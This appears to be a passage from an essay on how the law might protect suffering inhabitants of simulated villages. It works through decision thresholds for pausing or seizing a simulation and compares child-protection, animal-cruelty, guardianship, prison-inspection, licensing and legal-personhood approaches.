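Shorter deadlines would not solve this. To reach the villagers within 24 hours of their own time, an inspector would have to arrive 86 seconds after the report, and she would have to finish the 45-day investigation in about 65 minutes. The authority would therefore need its power to slow or pause the village from the start. It could pause the village while a judge reads the application, then run it at outside speed, with the fear controls locked, while the guardian talks to people.

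A slow village causes a different problem. If it ran at a hundredth of outside speed, a 45-day investigation would last about 11 hours for the villagers, which is good for them. But a one-year limit on suing the authority would expire in less than four of their days. The villagers' time limits, like the officials' deadlines, should therefore be measured in the villagers' time.

These calculations matter less if subjective time has little moral importance. In *Welfare and felt duration*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen accepts that pain is worse the longer it lasts, but doubts that how long it seems to last matters in itself. He argues that no one has explained subjective duration in a way that makes it plausible that it does. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the usual reply that we already measure happiness and suffering as the subject feels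 them, so we should measure time that way too. The post objects that this reply seems to work only for hedonists, who think that wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain.

If Mogensen is right, an hour of fear that seems to a villager to last a week may be no worse than any other hour of fear. But the case for acting quickly in a fast village doesn't depend entirely on how long things seem to last. During a 45-day investigation, 123 years would pass in the village. Children would be born, grow up afraid and die, so the number of people the studio had harmed would grow even if each harm were measured by an outside clock.

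### The rule for acting

An authority that has paused a village still has to decide whether to take it from the studio. The earlier comparison of mistakes gave a judge a single threshold, and the authority can also use it to rank the steps.

Each step has its own cost if the suspicion is wrong, C, and prevents its own amount of harm if the suspicion is right, H. As before, a step does more good than harm on average when the probability of cruelty, p, is high enough:

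p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that stopping real cruelty prevents 60 units of harm, that wrongly removing a village causes 40, and that wrongly pausing one causes 2. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. Removal is then justified if the probability of cruelty is above 40/(40 + 60), which is 40 per cent, while a pause is justified if it is above 2/(2 + 60), or about 3 per cent.

A harm of 40 is closer to that of taking a child from her home than to that of changing the passwords to a simulated village. If a takeover left the villagers where they were and did a harm of 10, the threshold would fall to 10/70, or about 14 per cent.

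In the example, the pause has the same H as removal because an inspection follows it and the authority ends any cruelty the inspection finds. A pause without an inspection would prevent only the harm that would have happened during it. A three-day pause would prevent three days of fear in a village running at outside speed, or more than eight years of fear in one running a thousand times as fast. If the prevented harm came to only 2 units, the threshold would be one half.

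A pause with an inspection also does better than immediate removal, however strong the suspicion is. The figures below give the average gain or loss compared with doing nothing, assuming the inspection always finds the truth.

| Probability of cruelty | Remove at once | Pause, inspect, and remove only if cruel |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −38 | −0.8 |
| 10% | −30 | +4.2 |
| 40% | 0 | +22.8 |
| 90% | +50 | +53.8 |

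If the probability of cruelty is 10 per cent, for example, removal gives 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 40 = −30, while the pause gives 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 2 = 4.2. Caseworkers have no option like the pause, because a child's life goes on while they decide. Real inspections would miss some cruelty and report some that wasn't there, so the pause's actual advantage would be smaller.

### Objections to an easy pause

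A cost of 2 may be too low. The studio would lose subscribers during a week's pause, and some might not come back. A researcher could lose an experiment that had run for years if it depended on a link to something outside the simulation that kept going during the pause. These losses would be unfair if an inspection found no cruelty. Requiring the authority to pay compensation in such cases would reduce the builder's losses and give officials a reason to be careful. A cost of 20 would raise the threshold for a pause to 25 per cent, which an employee's detailed report might still meet.

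The villagers could also object to a pause, even though they would feel nothing during it and lose no days of their own. An ordinary computer already stops between the ticks of its clock, billions of times a second, which is a good reason to think that a pause would not kill them. It could still harm them. If the village traded with a neighbouring simulated village that kept running, a woman visiting there could wait ten years for her husband, who would think she had left that morning.

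A pause can also wrong people without hurting them, just as a doctor would wrong a healthy adult by putting her to sleep for a week without asking, even if she woke up feeling well. In an emergency, doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent because they can't ask her and delay would be dangerous. The authority could defend a short pause on similar grounds. That defense weakens as the pause goes on, since officials could restart the village at the same speed as the outside world and ask. They could also ask in advance, while a world is running well, by holding a general vote on whether its inhabitants would want an outsider to stop it if something went badly wrong.

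The last objection is that officials will pause worlds too often because a pause does little harm. At the 3 per cent threshold, about 97 of every 100 pauses would interrupt a builder who had done nothing cruel. The rule does forbid some of the worst overuse. In the earlier example of software that searched 100,000 worlds, only 90 of 5,085 alarms were correct, which is below the threshold. Pausing every flagged world would prevent 90 × 60 = 5,400 units of harm and cause 4,995 × 2 = 9,990. Pausing 100 worlds that employees had reported, 20 of them cruel, would prevent 1,200 units and cause only 160.

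But the rule treats each pause as a separate event. A builder paused every month would lose far more than 2 units each time, because people would not subscribe to a world that kept stopping. Officials also choose the numbers in the formula, so an official who wants to pause a village can always choose a larger H. The law should therefore require a specific report, as well as a 3 per cent chance, for a pause of a few hours. A longer pause should require the evidence that would justify a search.

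Even legal time limits would not be enough on their own. In *In re R. B.*, a Georgia case published on vLex, the judges agreed with a mother that officials who took her children had not held the hearing due within 72 hours, given her reasonable notice or obtained the written findings that the law required. The mother could complain, but paused villagers would not know that a deadline had passed, and a failing studio might not complain either if an authority had wrongly paused its villagers.

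A pause should end automatically unless a judge extends it. If nothing else changed, the villagers would wake up in the same terror, so the village should restart with the studio's controls over their fear locked, and it should run at the same speed as the outside world. The studio should get those controls back only after a judge has heard from the villagers' lawyer.

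## Would another body of law fit better than child protection?

Child-protection law needs so many changes to suit a simulated village that a legislature might reasonably start from another body of law. Four others already govern people who hold power over beings that can't easily resist it.

| Body of law | Who holds the power | What limits it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection | A parent | Serious harm to the child | Caseworkers and judges, usually after a report |
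| Animal-cruelty law | An owner | Needless suffering | Police, and sometimes officers of private societies |
| Adult guardianship | A guardian whom a court appoints | The ward's own good, and the terms of the appointment | The court |
| Prison inspection | The prison's staff | Standards of decent treatment | Inspectors who visit without needing a suspicion |
| Licensing | Anyone who passes a test | The conditions of the licence | Officials, before the activity starts |

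Prison inspection probably comes closest to the builder's position, but animal-cruelty law would be the easiest to extend, because the villagers, like animals, are currently property.

### Cruelty to animals

Before the American Civil War, the common law punished people who hurt animals out of malice or in a way that offended the public, but it did not treat the animal's pain as a reason for punishment. Priest's *Enforcing Sympathy* describes how this changed. A New York statute of 1867 made it a crime to inflict needless pain on an animal. Judges applied it to owners and to acts on private property, and they did not require malice. The statute also let officers of the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA), a private body founded a year earlier, arrest offenders without a warrant. In *People v. Brunell* (1874), a jury convicted the operators of a New York bus company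 who had made a badly injured horse pull a bus. The judge told the jurors that thousands of bus horses were "now pleading with you" to examine the evidence carefully.

A similar statute for simulated worlds would avoid several difficult arguments. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the studio made the villagers suffer needlessly, not that they are persons or that the studio doesn't own them. A charity's officers could pursue cases that the state ignored. Legislatures can also extend such laws to new kinds of being as evidence accumulates, as the United Kingdom did for octopuses, crabs and their relatives after a 2021 review concluded that they are sentient.

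Animal-welfare law, however, lets an owner do almost anything with animals that don't suffer, including selling them, breeding from them and having them painlessly killed. Under the same rules, the studio could delete a contented village because its server contract was up for renewal. Because the law bans only "needless" suffering, a court could also weigh the suffering against the owner's purpose. The studio should lose that comparison because its purpose is entertainment, but a research laboratory would have a better case. Rules that let scientists infect mice when the research seems worthwhile would poorly protect inhabitants intelligent enough to read.

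### Mary Ellen Wilson

One famous story seems to show animal law rescuing a child. The Humane Society of Missouri's *HSMO history figure Henry Bergh* recounts how the ASPCA's founder carried a beaten ten-year-old called Mary Ellen, wrapped in a horse blanket, into a New York courtroom in 1874. He asked the court to treat her like a "dumb animal", because the law protected animals from such abuse but not her.

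American Heritage's *The First Chapter of Children's Rights* gives a fuller and rather different account. Mary Ellen Wilson's father died in the Civil War, and her mother could not keep up payments to the woman who looked after the girl. The city's charities department gave Mary Ellen to a couple named McCormack without asking the husband to prove his claim to be her father. The couple promised yearly reports on her, but the department received only two. After McCormack died, his widow married a man named Connolly. She beat Mary Ellen almost daily and hardly ever let her out.

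A landlady told Etta Wheeler, a Methodist caseworker, about a girl who was being abused. The police wanted proof of assault before they would act, and the charities would take the girl only if somebody brought her to them lawfully. Wheeler's niece then remarked that the child was a member of the animal kingdom, so Henry Bergh, the founder of the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, might help.

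The niece's remark was a reason to ask Bergh for help, but nobody used it as a legal argument. Bergh sent a detective, and his lawyer, Elbridge Gerry, then petitioned under section 65 of New York's Habeas Corpus Act, which let a judge send for anyone in illegal custody who was likely to suffer irreparable injury. Gerry argued that the Connollys were neither the girl's parents nor her lawful custodians. A jury convicted Mary Connolly of assault and battery, and the judge sentenced her to a year's hard labour. Lela Costin, a historian of social work quoted in JSTOR Daily's *Origins of Child Protection*, names a different old writ but agrees that Gerry's approach had nothing to do with animal cruelty. Bergh testified that he had not used any of the animal laws and was acting as any humane citizen would. Watkins (1990), in *The Mary Ellen Myth*, complained that the legend was still widespread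 in social work writing more than a century later.

Animal law did influence child protection, but mostly afterwards. In December 1874, Bergh, Gerry and a colleague founded the New York Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, which investigated more than 300 suspected cases in its first year. Priest cites research by the historian Susan Pearson showing that animal-cruelty laws were the first legal basis for prosecuting cruelty to children. When Gerry promoted a bill to punish wrongs to children, a newspaper warned that Bergh could now "break into the garrets of the poor", according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Mary Ellen McCormack and the Early Case*.

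The correction matters for the villagers because habeas corpus is a remedy for persons. In 2022 New York's highest court refused, by five votes to two, to grant it to Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, holding that it protects the liberty of human beings. Animal-cruelty law already covered Happy, but she stayed in the zoo. If a court treated the villagers like Happy, it could punish the studio for hurting them but could not ask whether the studio had any right to keep them.

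### Pets, children and villagers

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, compare the makers of artificial beings to pet owners as well as parents. They point out that a child or a dog, unlike a friend or an employee, never agrees in advance to become vulnerable, so whoever makes it vulnerable owes it special care.

They expect the obligations to vary with the kind of being and how it was made, and they suggest that moral consideration may come in degrees. One village could therefore need two kinds of law. Animal-cruelty law, perhaps with a stronger rule against killing, would be adequate for a simulated dog that feels pain but can't reason, but not for the dog's owner, an intelligent woman of forty. Animal-cruelty law would also be a sensible stopgap for minds that nobody can yet classify, because it protects any creature that suffers, regardless of its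 intelligence.

### Guardians for adults

Adult guardianship law at least treats its subject as a person. A court must find that an adult can't make certain decisions herself before it appoints a guardian for her. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that every adult has capacity, and forbids officials to infer incapacity merely from an unwise choice. Someone lacks capacity for a decision only if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate her choice.

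The forty-year-old villager easily passes this test. She may not know that she lives on a computer, but ignorance is not an impairment. To put her under a guardian, a court would have to declare falsely that she is impaired, and she would lose control of decisions she is able to make.

Guardians of capable people can also profit from them. In 2008 a California court placed the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship, the state's term for adult guardianship, with her father as a conservator. She kept recording and performed in Las Vegas for several years without the legal power to run her own affairs. Her fans campaigned against the arrangement, and the court ended it in November 2021, a few months after she had publicly asked it to. A studio that became the guardian of villagers it shows to subscribers would have the same conflict of interest, and the villagers would have no fans to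 campaign for them.

A builder could also cause incapacity. If he wiped everyone's memory each night, no villager could retain information for long. The law would have to make him restore the memories if he could, and it would have to give any guardianship to someone else.

Guardianship has one feature worth copying for inhabitants whose minds really are limited. Under the English Act, a person's capacity is judged separately for each decision. A villager with a permanently childlike mind could choose her friends and her supper while somebody else dealt with the hosting company.

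### Prison inspectors

Prison law doesn't require the people it protects to be incapable. Most prisoners are competent adults who need outside help because their keepers control the doors, the food and the post. The builder of a simulation controls its inhabitants' moods and memories as well.

The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, in force since 2006, requires each state that joins to set up independent national inspectors and to accept visits from an international subcommittee. Both may visit any place where the state holds people or allows others to hold them, without first suspecting that anything is wrong. They can privately interview anyone they choose, and the state must not punish anyone for talking to them. They report what they find and recommend changes, which the authorities must discuss with them, but they can't free or fine anyone.

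Routine visits would suit a closed world, where outsiders may never see enough to report. They also carry no accusation, so false alarms would do less harm than they do when software searches unprompted. A visit would inconvenience a hobbyist without disgracing them, much as a routine hygiene inspection does a restaurant owner.

Inspection is difficult because there are so many worlds. Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 worlds are cruel. If inspectors could visit 2,000 randomly chosen worlds a year, they would reach about two of the cruel ones. They should therefore visit some kinds of world more often, such as those with large populations, those whose owners make money from suffering, and those that run fast.

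Unlike a prison governor, a builder could also deceive the inspector by showing her a contented copy of the village while the frightened one runs elsewhere. She would have to check that the people she interviews are the ones the subscribers watch, perhaps by buying a subscription.

Prison inspectors look only at how staff treat prisoners, because a judge has already decided that the prisoners should be there, usually for a fixed time. No judge sentenced the villagers, and they have no release date. Someone with a prison inspector's powers could have the winter made milder, but she couldn't ask why the villagers have to stay or take the village from the studio. The authority would still need something like a family court to do either.

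### A licence before the first villager

Inspectors visit worlds that already have people in them. In *Licensing Parents*, LaFollette (1980) argued that the state should act before any harm could happen, by requiring every human parent to have a licence. His principle, which he thought explained why drivers and doctors need licences, was that licensing is desirable in theory for any activity that can harm others and takes competence to do safely. If there is also a moderately reliable test of that competence, he argued, the state ought to require a licence.

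Raising children clearly meets the first two conditions. For the third, LaFollette cited researchers at Nashville General Hospital, who used a short interview to classify a fifth of the people they questioned as high-risk. After a year, serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as among the rest. He wanted to exclude only very bad parents, and anybody who failed could try again. *Licensing parents revisited* (LaFollette, 2010) defends the idea by comparing parents with the professionals whom states already license.

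Most of the people such a test caught would be harmless, as in a search of every simulated world. Suppose one low-risk family in fifty has a serious breakdown. At four and a half times that rate, about one high-risk family in eleven would have one, so a state that refused all high-risk families would turn away ten adequate families for each bad one. Shields (2020), in *Parental Licensing as Harm Reduction*, doubts that this is decisive, because a child's interest in escaping abuse far outweighs an adult's interest in raising a child.

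Shields worries more about enforcement and officials. He sees three ways to enforce parental licensing. The state could sterilise everybody and reverse the operation for those who pass, take newborns from unlicensed parents, or pay people to take the test, which would put most pressure on the poor. States that have judged parents' fitness on a large scale have a terrible record, including the removal of Aboriginal children in Australia and indigenous children in Canada.

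Most of these objections weaken when someone deliberately creates minds on a computer. The state could enforce the rule by requiring owners to register powerful chips and allowing hosting companies to run simulated minds only for licensed builders. Refusing a licence would not leave a newborn in need of a home, because the village would not exist yet. The builder could change the design, for example by making the winter milder, and apply again the next month.

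The test could also be better. An official who assesses a couple has to guess how two strangers will care for a crying baby at night. Unlike a parent, a builder could submit the design itself, including the settings for fear and hunger. The application could also state how much money is set aside to keep the world running and name a custodian who has agreed to take over.

Several objections remain, though:

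- **Unregistered hardware.** A register of data centres would miss a single chip in somebody's basement, which on Shiller's lower estimate could be enough for a village. It would also miss any server in a country without a register.
- **Changes after approval.** A builder can turn up the fear on the morning after he gets his licence. Drivers pass a test, and there are still traffic police.
- **Accidental minds.** A company that trains a system to write vivid fiction might create characters who really suffer without meaning to. It wouldn't know that it needed a licence.
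- **Worlds that already exist.** On the day the law takes effect, some villages will have inhabitants but no licence, and refusing one then would be much like taking a newborn. The authority should supervise the builder or find a custodian instead.
- **Officials' tastes.** LaFollette replies that licensing officials would be no more likely to abuse their power over parents than over drivers, and that people could appeal. But a driving examiner doesn't judge how anybody should live. A panel that reviewed designs for villages might refuse one with a strict religion or without private property, and the people who would have lived there could never object.

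The last point is a reason to keep the test narrow, as LaFollette wanted. Officials would ask about severe suffering, money and a successor, and would leave the village's customs alone.

### A sense for other people's pain

Lawmakers could also build a limit into the simulated world. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, imagine people who have moved their minds into personal simulated universes. They worry about the non-player characters there, the video-game term for characters that no player controls. Such a character's mind might be so strange that a well-meaning person could hurt it without noticing.

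They would require each human in such a world to have an extra sense for measured signs of suffering in the characters she deals with. When the signs reach a set threshold, she must stop what she is doing. If she carries on, the system could stop her automatically, and she might face punishment. Such a sense would have warned the hobbyist about his village's hunger setting the first time he sat down to dinner with the inhabitants.

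The proposal would do little about the studio. Ziesche and Yampolskiy admit that a sadist might enjoy watching characters hurt one another, as people enjoy a cockfight, or might order one to hurt another. Neither would trigger the sensor, because it responds only to harm that the human causes directly. The studio's subscribers only watch, and its directors never enter the village, so neither group would feel anything. The proposal also relies on somebody knowing which measurements indicate suffering, and on a superintelligent AI to run the worlds and enforce the rule. The villagers would then depend on that AI's goodwill instead of the studio's.

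### Villagers as claimants

Under all of these arrangements, the villagers must wait for somebody else to act. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue that some future AI systems should have legal standing of their own. Most legal systems divide the world into subjects, who have rights and duties, and objects, which have neither. AI systems are objects wherever the law has addressed the question. Alexander and colleagues base their argument mainly on legal coherence, not the systems' welfare. They expect judges to issue increasingly tangled rulings about AI systems that are legally objects but that people want to marry, emancipate or name in a will.

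One account distinguishes two kinds of legal person. A corporation is a fictional person, which the law creates and can abolish. A human being is a non-fictional person, whom the law recognises because of what she is. The account calls this recognition legal identity, and it brings basic rights, including life, due process and freedom from slavery. Rivers with legal personhood count as fictional persons, because the legal person is really an organisation of people with duties towards the river.

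A village could have either kind of personhood. A fictional person might be a company that owned the village's servers and could sue the studio. But human directors would speak for it, and they might never ask the villagers what they wanted. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes something similar for advanced AI systems. Each would operate through a company with a limited purpose, under a holding company that humans control. He designed this to settle who is responsible when an AI system acts on its own, and he takes no position on whether such systems have moral status. The villagers instead need protection from the humans in control. A company of this kind could still be a useful owner for the servers if the studio had no part in the holding company.

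If each villager had legal identity, the studio could not own her. She could sue it in her own right for assault or false imprisonment, as any adult outside the simulation could, without first having to show that the state had a duty to rescue her.

However, children already have legal identity, and it didn't stop Joshua DeShaney's father from beating him. A right to sue is of little use to someone who can't reach a court, so the villagers would still need the postbox, the inspectors and a lawyer.

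Registration would also raise odd problems. Under the United Nations' definition, legal identity begins when an authority registers a birth and ends when it registers a death. If the studio restored a drowned woman from a save point, the registrar would have to cancel her death certificate. If the studio copied her village 10,000 times, 10,000 women would share a name, a birthday and a claim to the same house. Alexander and colleagues limit their proposal to systems that are suitably advanced and distinct from one another, which would exclude simulated dogs and might exclude some of the copies.

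Somebody must also decide who qualifies, and a villager whom a court wrongly classed as an object would have no standing to appeal. Under Section 65 of the old New York act, the judge sent for Mary Ellen because there was good evidence that she would suffer irreparable injury if he waited, and the lawful arrangements for her custody came later. A similar rule could let a lawyer bring the villagers' case to court, and stop the studio from deleting them, before anyone ruled on whether they are persons.
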